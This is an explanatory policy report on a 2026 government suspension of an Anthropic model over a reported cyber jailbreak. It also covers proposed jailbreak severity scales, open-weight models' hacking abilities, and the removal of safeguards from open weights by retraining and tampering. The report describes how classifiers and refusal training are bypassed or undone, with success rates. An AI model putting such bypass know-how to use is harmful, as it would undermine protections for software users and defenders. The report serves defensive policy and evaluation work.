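The claim about the NSA comes from a White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), who said the agency's review left officials feeling they had "proof". In the same account, Amodei asked for more time and information without promising to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". The denial that Anthropic refused a repair appears in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

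These versions of the phone calls conflict less than they seem to. Saying "this isn't serious, show me more" is not a refusal to fix the problem, but an official who wants the model offline within 90 minutes may take it as one.

The dispute over severity is more technical, and the published evidence favours Anthropic. On 30 June Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

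Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

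Even if weaker models could find every flaw listed in the report, the same technique might have unlocked more dangerous abilities on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The most convincing test would be to use it on code with flaws that only Mythos can find, and Anthropic's published account does not describe such a test.

### The other reasons officials gave

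One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. This suggests that the jailbreak was not the only reason for the order. Anthropic could retrain a classifier, but that might not be enough to end the order, and the company could do little about the security of government computers.

Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. Officials also complained that the company had released Fable 5 before the government set up the clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws that Trump had ordered on 2 June. That order made testing before release voluntary, so Anthropic had not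 broken any rule.

Sacks denied any link to the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed officials' choice of "a blunt instrument" over a more precise one partly to clashing personalities.

The government never published its reasons for the order. Just Security noted in June that it had not released the order itself or its legal basis either. The public knows the letter's contents from Anthropic and from journalists who saw it, and knows of the NSA's review only from officials' remarks.

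### How Fable 5 came back

Senior Anthropic engineers flew to Washington the weekend after the order, but the first talks ended without agreement. Over the next two weeks, the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained the classifier described earlier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

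If Moussouris is right about what the researchers asked, the new classifier's extra false positives were hard to avoid, because the technique consisted of requests that defenders also make. Anthropic had blocked such requests only to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones.

Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That conclusion is awkward for the department, which had just ordered the model's withdrawal over a weakness in the old safeguards. But it does not settle how serious Amazon's finding was, since even strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap.

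Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had by then made four undertakings:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic engineers will work alongside the government's testers.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing.
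- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it had already begun to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, so they do not show what Commerce had demanded. It is equally unclear what, if anything, the government agreed to in return. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. The word "approve" is surprising because Trump's order of 2 June had expressly avoided creating a system of pre-release approval. An official had told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above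 would have to go through the administration, and another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

### The case for acting first

Officials who hear of a dangerous jailbreak rarely have time to study it. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export lawyer, defends the order as the cautious choice. The government stops the possible leak before debating the technical details, because a company can restore access to a model later but nobody can take back what an attacker has already learned from it.

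This argument does not require officials to be sure, or even to think the danger likely. Let p be the chance that a jailbreak is serious, H the damage it would then do each day, and C the daily cost of switching the model off. Withdrawal makes sense when

p × H > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day without the model costs its users $100 million and that a serious jailbreak would do $10 billion of damage a day. The government should order the withdrawal if the chance of such a jailbreak is above 1%. Amazon knew the product well and had money invested in its success, so its warning might reasonably have put the chance above 1%.

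H is hard to estimate because it should include only damage that attackers could not do by other means. If GPT-5.5 gives the same help without a jailbreak, switching off Fable 5 prevents almost no damage. The shutdown also took Fable 5 away from people who were using it to repair software, and C should include their loss.

The calculation also changes as evidence comes in. If tests lower the chance from 1% to 0.1%, each further day offline costs ten times as much as the damage it can be expected to prevent. Anthropic said on the first evening that it had confirmed other models could do the same things. Officials did not have to accept this claim, but CAISI or the NSA could have checked it over the weekend by running Amazon's prompts on a few other models. The case for acting first is therefore much stronger for the first few days than for all 18.

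### The case against the order

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it objected to how the government acted in this case. In its statement, it called for a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts".

According to Anthropic, it had 90 minutes to respond to a threat that nobody had described to it, and the letter that followed did not describe the threat either. If so, Anthropic could not have fixed the fault from what the government told it, though it knew of Amazon's report and believed the order was based on it.

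The government had no published standard either. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no company could release a new model. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April, a broader failure than the one Amazon reported, and OpenAI kept its model on the market. The administration answered that only Mythos was capable enough to threaten national security. The test is coherent, but companies learned of it afterward from an unnamed official.

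If Mythos' abilities were the concern, the government also had stronger evidence than Amazon's report. CNAS notes that, according to the model card Anthropic published with Fable 5, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. An authority with a regular procedure for comparing jailbreaks would probably have examined the UK AISI jailbreak first.

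CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on models from several companies, and only then choose a response that matches the danger. Officials could still make a bad decision, but they would first know whether competing models could do the same thing.

### Powers written into law

Four alternatives to the June order have been proposed or enacted, and they differ in who has to be convinced, and of what.

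Anthropic's draft bill protects developers the most. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026, after the company circulated it in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amazon's finding would almost certainly have failed that test. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons that nobody had yet used might also fail, because a lawyer could argue that a catastrophe was possible but not imminent. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that a passage that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

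A month later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a broader scheme of mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Blocking a training run would stop a dangerous model from being built, leaving nothing to jailbreak. But officials would have to judge the danger before anyone could test the finished model, and the power would do little about a jailbreak discovered after release. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones.

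Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission have a model withdrawn, and Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights as makers of other regulated products. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, although it can skip the hearing in an emergency. Under the ordinary procedure, Anthropic would have had two weeks to answer instead of 90 minutes. The Commission could not have used this power on Fable 5 in June because its enforcement powers began only in August, but Europeans still lost access to the model through an American order in which they had no say.

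Britain has no equivalent "power to stop" a model's deployment. This is one of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee urged ministers in November 2026 to fill. Another is the lack of a definition of which harms and risks are acceptable. Without that definition, a minister with the power to halt a deployment would, like Lutnick in June, have no agreed test for when to use it. The committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament should make these decisions, not scientists or companies.

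A British order would also have limited reach. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so an order could probably only make a company stop serving people in Britain. That would be easier to obey than a rule about nationality, because companies already block countries by location, as Anthropic does with China, though some users get around the block.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. Human control includes being able to intervene when a system goes wrong. He presented the principles as the start of a conversation and did not propose a power to halt a model, according to the transcript that the committee's chair published (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

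A court hearing or a ten-day reply period may be too slow for a jailbreak that criminals are already using, but an order with no time limit can stay in force after the evidence for it no longer holds. Lawmakers could allow an emergency suspension that expires after, say, 72 hours unless a court extends it. The government would have to show the company the jailbreak technique at the start and present test results at the extension hearing. In the Fable 5 case, the suspension would have expired on the Monday evening, and to extend it, officials would have had to explain to a judge what Fable 5 had done that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not.

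## Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the US government spent much of June 2026 disagreeing about how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic called it narrow, while an adviser to the president compared the abilities behind it to a cyberweapon. Both could have been right, because "narrow" describes how many tasks a jailbreak works on and "cyberweapon" describes how much damage it could do. They had no common scale that measured breadth and damage separately.

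Developers also need a severity scale to decide which jailbreak reports to deal with first, since reports will keep arriving. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a 2026 newsletter article, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

### How the software industry scores flaws

Security teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for nearly two decades. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet and whether they need a password, and a published method turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The flaw in the clinic's booking software described earlier would score lower than one that let any stranger delete everything, because the attacker needs a patient's account and can read records but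 not change them.

FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, divides the questions into four groups in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification (2023). The Base group covers qualities of the flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. The Threat group covers things that change, mainly whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. The Environmental group adjusts the score for one organisation's circumstances, and the Supplemental group adds information without changing the score.

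### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a similar system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information | 0: no further | 4: expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
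| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on | 0: a single software flaw | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | 0: it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Full score: it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

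The first axis compares the jailbroken model with what attackers already have, such as programs that scan software for known weaknesses. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model lists 200 suspected flaws and only five are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out those five.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who is already good at hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on whether using the jailbreak requires skill with language models. A jailbreak that needs days of careful prompting but then produces an attack no human expert could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

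The assessor adds up the four scores to get an initial level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were five times as serious, one CJS-3 jailbreak would be as serious as 25 at CJS-1, so a company's yearly count of jailbreaks would be a poor measure of their seriousness without their levels.

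Two rules can override the sum. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise the initial level is a minimum, which assessors can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
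- The developer has no way to block it soon.
- It becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unrepaired findings.

The draft also includes worked examples, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the two extremes. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a request that yields a harmless demonstration attack like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

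A jailbreak's score can change even if its wording doesn't. In the earlier example of a tester who privately reports a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, the jailbreak scores zero on discoverability as long as she keeps it secret, and the maximum once someone else posts it on social media.

The draft is unclear about how to score a technique that anyone could find but that only one trusted person has reported, in confidence. A technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public" earns the full score, but one that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential earns zero. The higher score seems safer, because someone else could still find the technique.

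### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021. It affected Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to record events. Beraud (2024), writing for the software company Red Hat, says NIST gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10.

A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have ranked as severe. The attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of computers before anyone knew to protect them. A jailbreak that gets a current model to find the same flaw would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains no new capability.

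The flaw itself is still dangerous, for example to a hospital that runs an old copy of Log4j. Its CVSS Base score is designed to stay constant. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*, an online guide, records that on 11 February 2024, more than two years after the discovery, the EPSS estimate for Log4Shell was still 97.6%, higher than for 99.998% of published flaws. A CJS-0 grade therefore means only that the jailbreak added nothing to what attackers could already do.

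### Two other proposals

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating in November 2026. Its members already share jailbreaks under the agreement described in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, so they could use a common scale immediately. The headline of Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) lists three factors: capability gain, scope, and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four axes. The fourth, discoverability, has no obvious counterpart, but the headline alone is not enough to conclude that the Forum left it out.

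Ben Hayum of CNAS had published a different set of axes on 26 June, four days before Anthropic announced its own criteria:

| What the axis covers | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth, within cyberattacks | Universality, within one subject or across several |
| How long a task it survives | No separate axis | Depth |
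| How much skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Part of diffusion |
| How widely it is available | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How the axes combine | Addition, with two overriding rules | Judgement |

Depth ranges from a single exchange to a longer conversation to a long task that an agent carries out. By this measure, UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 became more serious once it worked on agent tasks. An assessor using Anthropic's scale would have to record this change under another criterion, perhaps breadth, since a broad technique is more likely to work at every step of a complicated attack.

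Hayum also distinguishes publishing a technique, which readers have to work out how to apply, from publishing a prompt, which they can paste in. A researcher who publishes only a general account of a repaired jailbreak, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, would therefore raise the diffusion score less than one who posts the full text.

The larger difference is that Hayum makes grading part of the government process described earlier, in which CAISI and the NSA reproduce each jailbreak and variations on it, and test them on several companies' models. The two agencies would share the grade across the government and decide when to tell the public. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. A grade could lead to action on the model or elsewhere. For instance, if a jailbreak gave many more people the means to attack water companies,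 the government could help those companies strengthen their networks.

### Developers marking their own work

A developer can get around Anthropic's rule against lowering a computed level by choosing low scores at the start. Capability gain is the most tempting score to lower, because changing it from 1 to 0 ends the scoring and the other three axes no longer count.

The grade for Amazon's finding about Fable 5 depends heavily on that axis. If weaker models can do the same things, as Anthropic reported, the jailbreak is CJS-0. That may be the right grade, but Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute over this finding, and a zero is reliable only if the test behind it is reliable. Assessors should therefore try a technique on difficult targets before they record a zero.

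Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FAR.AI tests models before release for many of the leading developers and knows people at others. Even so, the developers it deals with dispute how serious its findings are and decide on their own when to update their safeguards.

Some software companies score flaws in their own products too, but outsiders can usually check the scores. NIST scored Log4Shell, and anyone could download Log4j and examine the faulty code. An outsider checking a jailbreak's grade needs the secret prompts and access to the same version of the model and its classifiers, which the developer may already have changed.

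Resilient Cyber recommends moving the scale to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 and covers problems such as poisoned training data as well as jailbreaks. The project's founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and the article's author. A broad membership would make the rules more credible and might save companies from translating between rival scales, but it would not settle who applies the rules to a particular jailbreak.

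Developers do have advantages as graders, because they can check their logs to see whether anyone else has used the technique and can start within minutes. It would be reasonable to let the developer set a provisional grade and require it to publish its score on each axis. The person who reported the jailbreak would also score it, and a public tester such as CAISI would reproduce the attack if the two results differed by a level or more. CAISI should also have to publish its scores, because it belongs to the department that issued the June order.

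### What the addition assumes

Adding the four scores makes more sense than it may appear to. The expected damage from a jailbreak depends roughly on how much extra harm each attacker can do multiplied by how many attackers manage to use it. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log(a × b) = log a + log b

If each point on every axis stood for the same multiple, say three times the danger, adding points would be equivalent to multiplying the dangers. This fits Anthropic's description of the scale as logarithmic in spirit. It also explains why zero capability gain needs its own rule. Multiplying by zero would make the total zero, but adding a zero leaves the points from the other axes in place.

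The difficulty is that the points are only ranks. A capability gain of 2 is worse than a capability gain of 1, but nobody has measured how much worse, or whether the step matters as much as a step in discoverability. Compare two hypothetical jailbreaks:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with one flaw, known only to one tester | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
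| Modest help with several tasks, partly described online | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Both start at the same level, although the first calls for secrecy and a quick fix, while the second may need only routine work on a classifier. The axes also overlap. A technique that works on the first try is easier to find by accident, so the same quality may raise its score for both ease of weaponization and discoverability.

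An assessor can correct the first case by raising its level, since a dangerous enough output is one of the accepted reasons. But this relies on the kind of judgement that the sum was meant to replace, and the rules don't let the assessor lower the level when the sum overstates the danger. CVSS 4.0 doesn't use a plain sum. Its designers asked experts to compare groups of similar flaws and based the scores on the resulting order. A jailbreak scale could use the same method with a few dozen past cases. Until one does, anyone who reports a level should also report the four scores, so that readers can tell the two jailbreaks in the table apart.

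### A baseline that keeps moving

Measuring a jailbreak's capability gain against current tools can hide a gradual rise in what attackers can do. Suppose competitors match each new model's hacking skills within a few months. Almost every jailbreak then offers only a little more than attackers can get elsewhere, so almost all get low grades. After two years, attackers might have help that would have been graded critical at the start, even though no jailbreak was graded critical in that time.

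One company's weak safeguards could also lower the severity grades of jailbreaks on other companies' models. If assessors count an easily jailbroken Grok 4.5 as an existing tool, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-defended model scores zero. Anthropic's draft compares jailbreaks with scanners, public attack software and "comparable publicly deployed resources", but it is unclear whether that last category includes a rival's jailbroken model.

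The moving baseline is still right for an official deciding how to respond to one jailbreak today, because blocking it achieves little if the same help is available elsewhere. But it's a poor way to track the overall danger from year to year. CVSS handles this by separating the Base group, which stays fixed, from the Threat group, which changes. A jailbreak scale could likewise give one score for what the output would let a person do and another for how much of that is new. Each grade would also need a date, as the Log4Shell example shows.

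The fixed score could build on existing attempts to grade models. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework that names advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. These frameworks set capability thresholds at which a developer must add safeguards, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Each company sets its own thresholds, and the Forum concedes that those for cyber risks are hard to set and to test. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would give NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies six months to set common hazard levels modelled on those for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A jailbreak of a model at the highest hazard level would then deserve attention even if a rival at the same level had already been jailbroken.

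### Why biology needs its own scale

Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, although the company's bug bounty for jailbreaks concerns biological threats. The proposed hazard levels would cover all weapons of mass destruction, and Hayum's axes apply to any subject.

Extending the CJS scale beyond cybersecurity would require other ways to measure capability gain. In cybersecurity, an assessor can measure it fairly quickly by giving the same code to several models and checking which ones find the flaw. Nobody can quickly and safely check whether a recipe for a pathogen works, or whether a novice could follow it, so assessors would have to rely on specialists' opinions or slow controlled studies.

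Breadth would also need a different weight for biological risks. A cyber technique that works on a single flaw scores zero for breadth, which is sensible because the software's maker can repair that flaw. But one accurate answer about one pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe, and there may be no equivalent of a software update. An assessor could raise the final level, but the scale's default score should already be right in the most important cases.

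There is still a case for beginning with cyberattacks, because jailbreaks in that field have already caused a dispute with the government and assessors can test their grades against a long record of real flaws. The dollar estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also cover biology and chemistry, and they are easier to compare than CJS grades, since $278 is nearly five times $58 but nobody can say how many times worse CJS-3 is than CJS-2. However, the price of a jailbreak shows only how hard it is to obtain, and a cheap one may unlock nothing of value.

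### Turning a grade into a response

Critics of CVSS object mainly to how organisations use the score. Resilient Cyber reports that the US government for years relied on Base scores to set deadlines for repairing flaws in federal systems. These scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected computer. The article cites research finding that choosing flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. This is strong evidence against basing deadlines on the scores, but weaker evidence against CVSS itself, which FIRST presents as a way to communicate severity, not to predict attacks.

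The US cybersecurity agency CISA's directive BOD 26-04 replaced those deadlines with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a decision procedure in which staff answer a series of questions that lead to an action. EPSS predicts exploitation from more than 1,400 kinds of data. According to Resilient Cyber, it can give an organisation the same protection as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work.

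Nobody outside the AI companies could easily build an EPSS for jailbreaks. EPSS bases its predictions on data from security firms and networks that monitor attacks across the internet, but the evidence that people are using a jailbreak is mostly in each developer's private logs. Developers would have to share figures on use, such as the number of accounts that tried a technique each week.

A jailbreak's danger also depends on the product it targets. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's working computer systems. The same technique might get the chatbot to write something embarrassing and the agent to shut down a factory. The developer can grade the technique, but only the factory's owner knows what the agent is connected to. Resilient Cyber doubts that most companies will assess this risk, since most never adjusted their CVSS scores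 either.

A developer could therefore check use and access before assigning a severity level. If the logs show that criminals are already using the jailbreak, the developer would repair it the same day and tell the authorities, regardless of its total score. If nobody is using it, the grade would help the developer decide whether to prioritize the repair over other work.

Legislators may find it simpler to write a severity level into law, for example by requiring companies to report every jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above. A developer that rates its own jailbreaks could then avoid reporting one by rating it CJS-2, so such a law would need an outside grader from the day it took effect.

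## Models whose weights are public

The measures described so far depend on the developer still controlling the model. Suppose the criminal who attacked the hospital had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on his own machines. No company would have had a record of his conversations or an account to close. He might not have needed a jailbreak either, because he could have altered the model until it stopped refusing.

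### What the developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model, change it and pass on copies. This weakens almost every instrument at once:

| Instrument | While the developer runs the model | Once someone else runs a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | They check requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy can leave them out |
| Refusal training | Users cannot alter it | Further training can undo it |
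| Monitoring | The developer can spot patterns and close accounts | The developer sees nothing |
| Disclosure and repair | One repair protects everyone | A repaired version reaches only those who choose to install it |
| Incident reporting | The developer can search its logs | The developer may never learn of the misuse |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

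Refusal training still affects people who use the model as published, but recent open-weight models refuse few requests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of them worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a government report, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, similarly reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of other open models.

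### How far open models lag behind

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June, and with the leading American closed models.

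One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a working attack, and the last stage is being able to run any code on the target. The other test is a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

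| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws on which the model reached the last stage | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

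The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for the comparison, so it measures the difference in the models' abilities. An ordinary customer cannot get all the help a closed model is able to give. For an attacker without a jailbreak, the practical gap is therefore smaller than the gap in the table.

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap within weeks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In September, CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

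Testers often measure the gap in months by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for open models released in most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two groups used different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers cannot easily train for questions they have never seen, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

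An open model can be dangerous without matching the best closed one. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI on the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code of some Firefox security fixes before users receive them. Using that code, the open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. If a victim opened a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000. The model failed against Chrome after similar spending.

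Low prices also let attackers try more often. In UK AISI's tests, a full-length attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one attempt with Opus would buy 71 with DeepSeek. More attempts help only if the model has some chance of success, and until recently cheap models often had none. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports tests by the security company XBOW in which cheaper models, including open ones, could finish moderately complex tasks that they could not finish six months earlier.

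### Testing before an irreversible release

A government can still act before the weights come out. The damage to expect from a release depends on the chance p that the model gives attackers a serious new ability, the damage H they would then do each day, and the number of days T for which they could keep doing it:

expected damage = p × H × T

Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer hosting its own model needs 10 days to notice and block a dangerous use. If the weights are public, attackers can continue that use until potential victims have protected themselves, which might take 200 days. The expected damage is 20 times as large. By the same reasoning, an authority that would accept a 1% chance of a serious danger in a hosted model should accept only a 0.05% chance in an open one.

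Testers can examine a hosted model together with its classifiers and monitoring, but they should assume that someone will remove these safeguards from an open model. They should measure what the open model can do once it no longer refuses. They should also retrain it on dangerous material, since an attacker could do so.

Neither institute could have stopped the release of Kimi K3's weights. They published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights, and Moonshot then released them. The Commons committee found that British law has no rule requiring safety evidence before release. Such a rule would need to leave time to act on the evidence.

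Staged access gives some of that time. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, adds that selected security partners took part in the evaluation. The article contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration schemes of OpenAI and Anthropic.

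The two-week delay did not produce lasting safeguards. Anthropic's researchers got past them in September, and Epoch AI triggered none in its Firefox experiment in October. A delay is more useful for fixing flaws in likely targets. Selected defenders whom Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, through Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Many organisations take longer than two weeks to install an update, so a delay of several months would protect more of them. Meanwhile, the developer could offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse.

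### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safeguards added after pre-training mostly suppress what a model has learned, and someone with the weights can undo that suppression. A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the filtering of training data on biology, training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In one version, a classifier then checked some of these documents and kept those that looked harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

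The team tested the models with exam questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess possible answers one at a time. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The filtered models also withstood much more retraining than other models. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred retraining steps, each using one small batch of text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid one of the best earlier methods but had no effect on the filtered models. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore less likely to remove the protection by accident.

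These results have limits. The retraining took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and a determined group could use far more computing power. The models were small, and the questions measured knowledge, which is only part of what someone needs to make a weapon. A filtered model could also use dangerous information that a user supplied, such as through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, helped, but no combination of safeguards held when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information with a search tool can also read it without the model's help.

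They tried teaching the models false information about biological threats as well, which gave no clear improvement over filtering.

Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out specialised papers on viruses and still have a good general assistant, but much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, and a model that had never learned it would be of little use to software companies.

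Other researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove after pre-training. The evidence that this works is weaker and harder to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. It offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that current defences improve safety but leave the harmful knowledge in the model, where attackers can still reach it.

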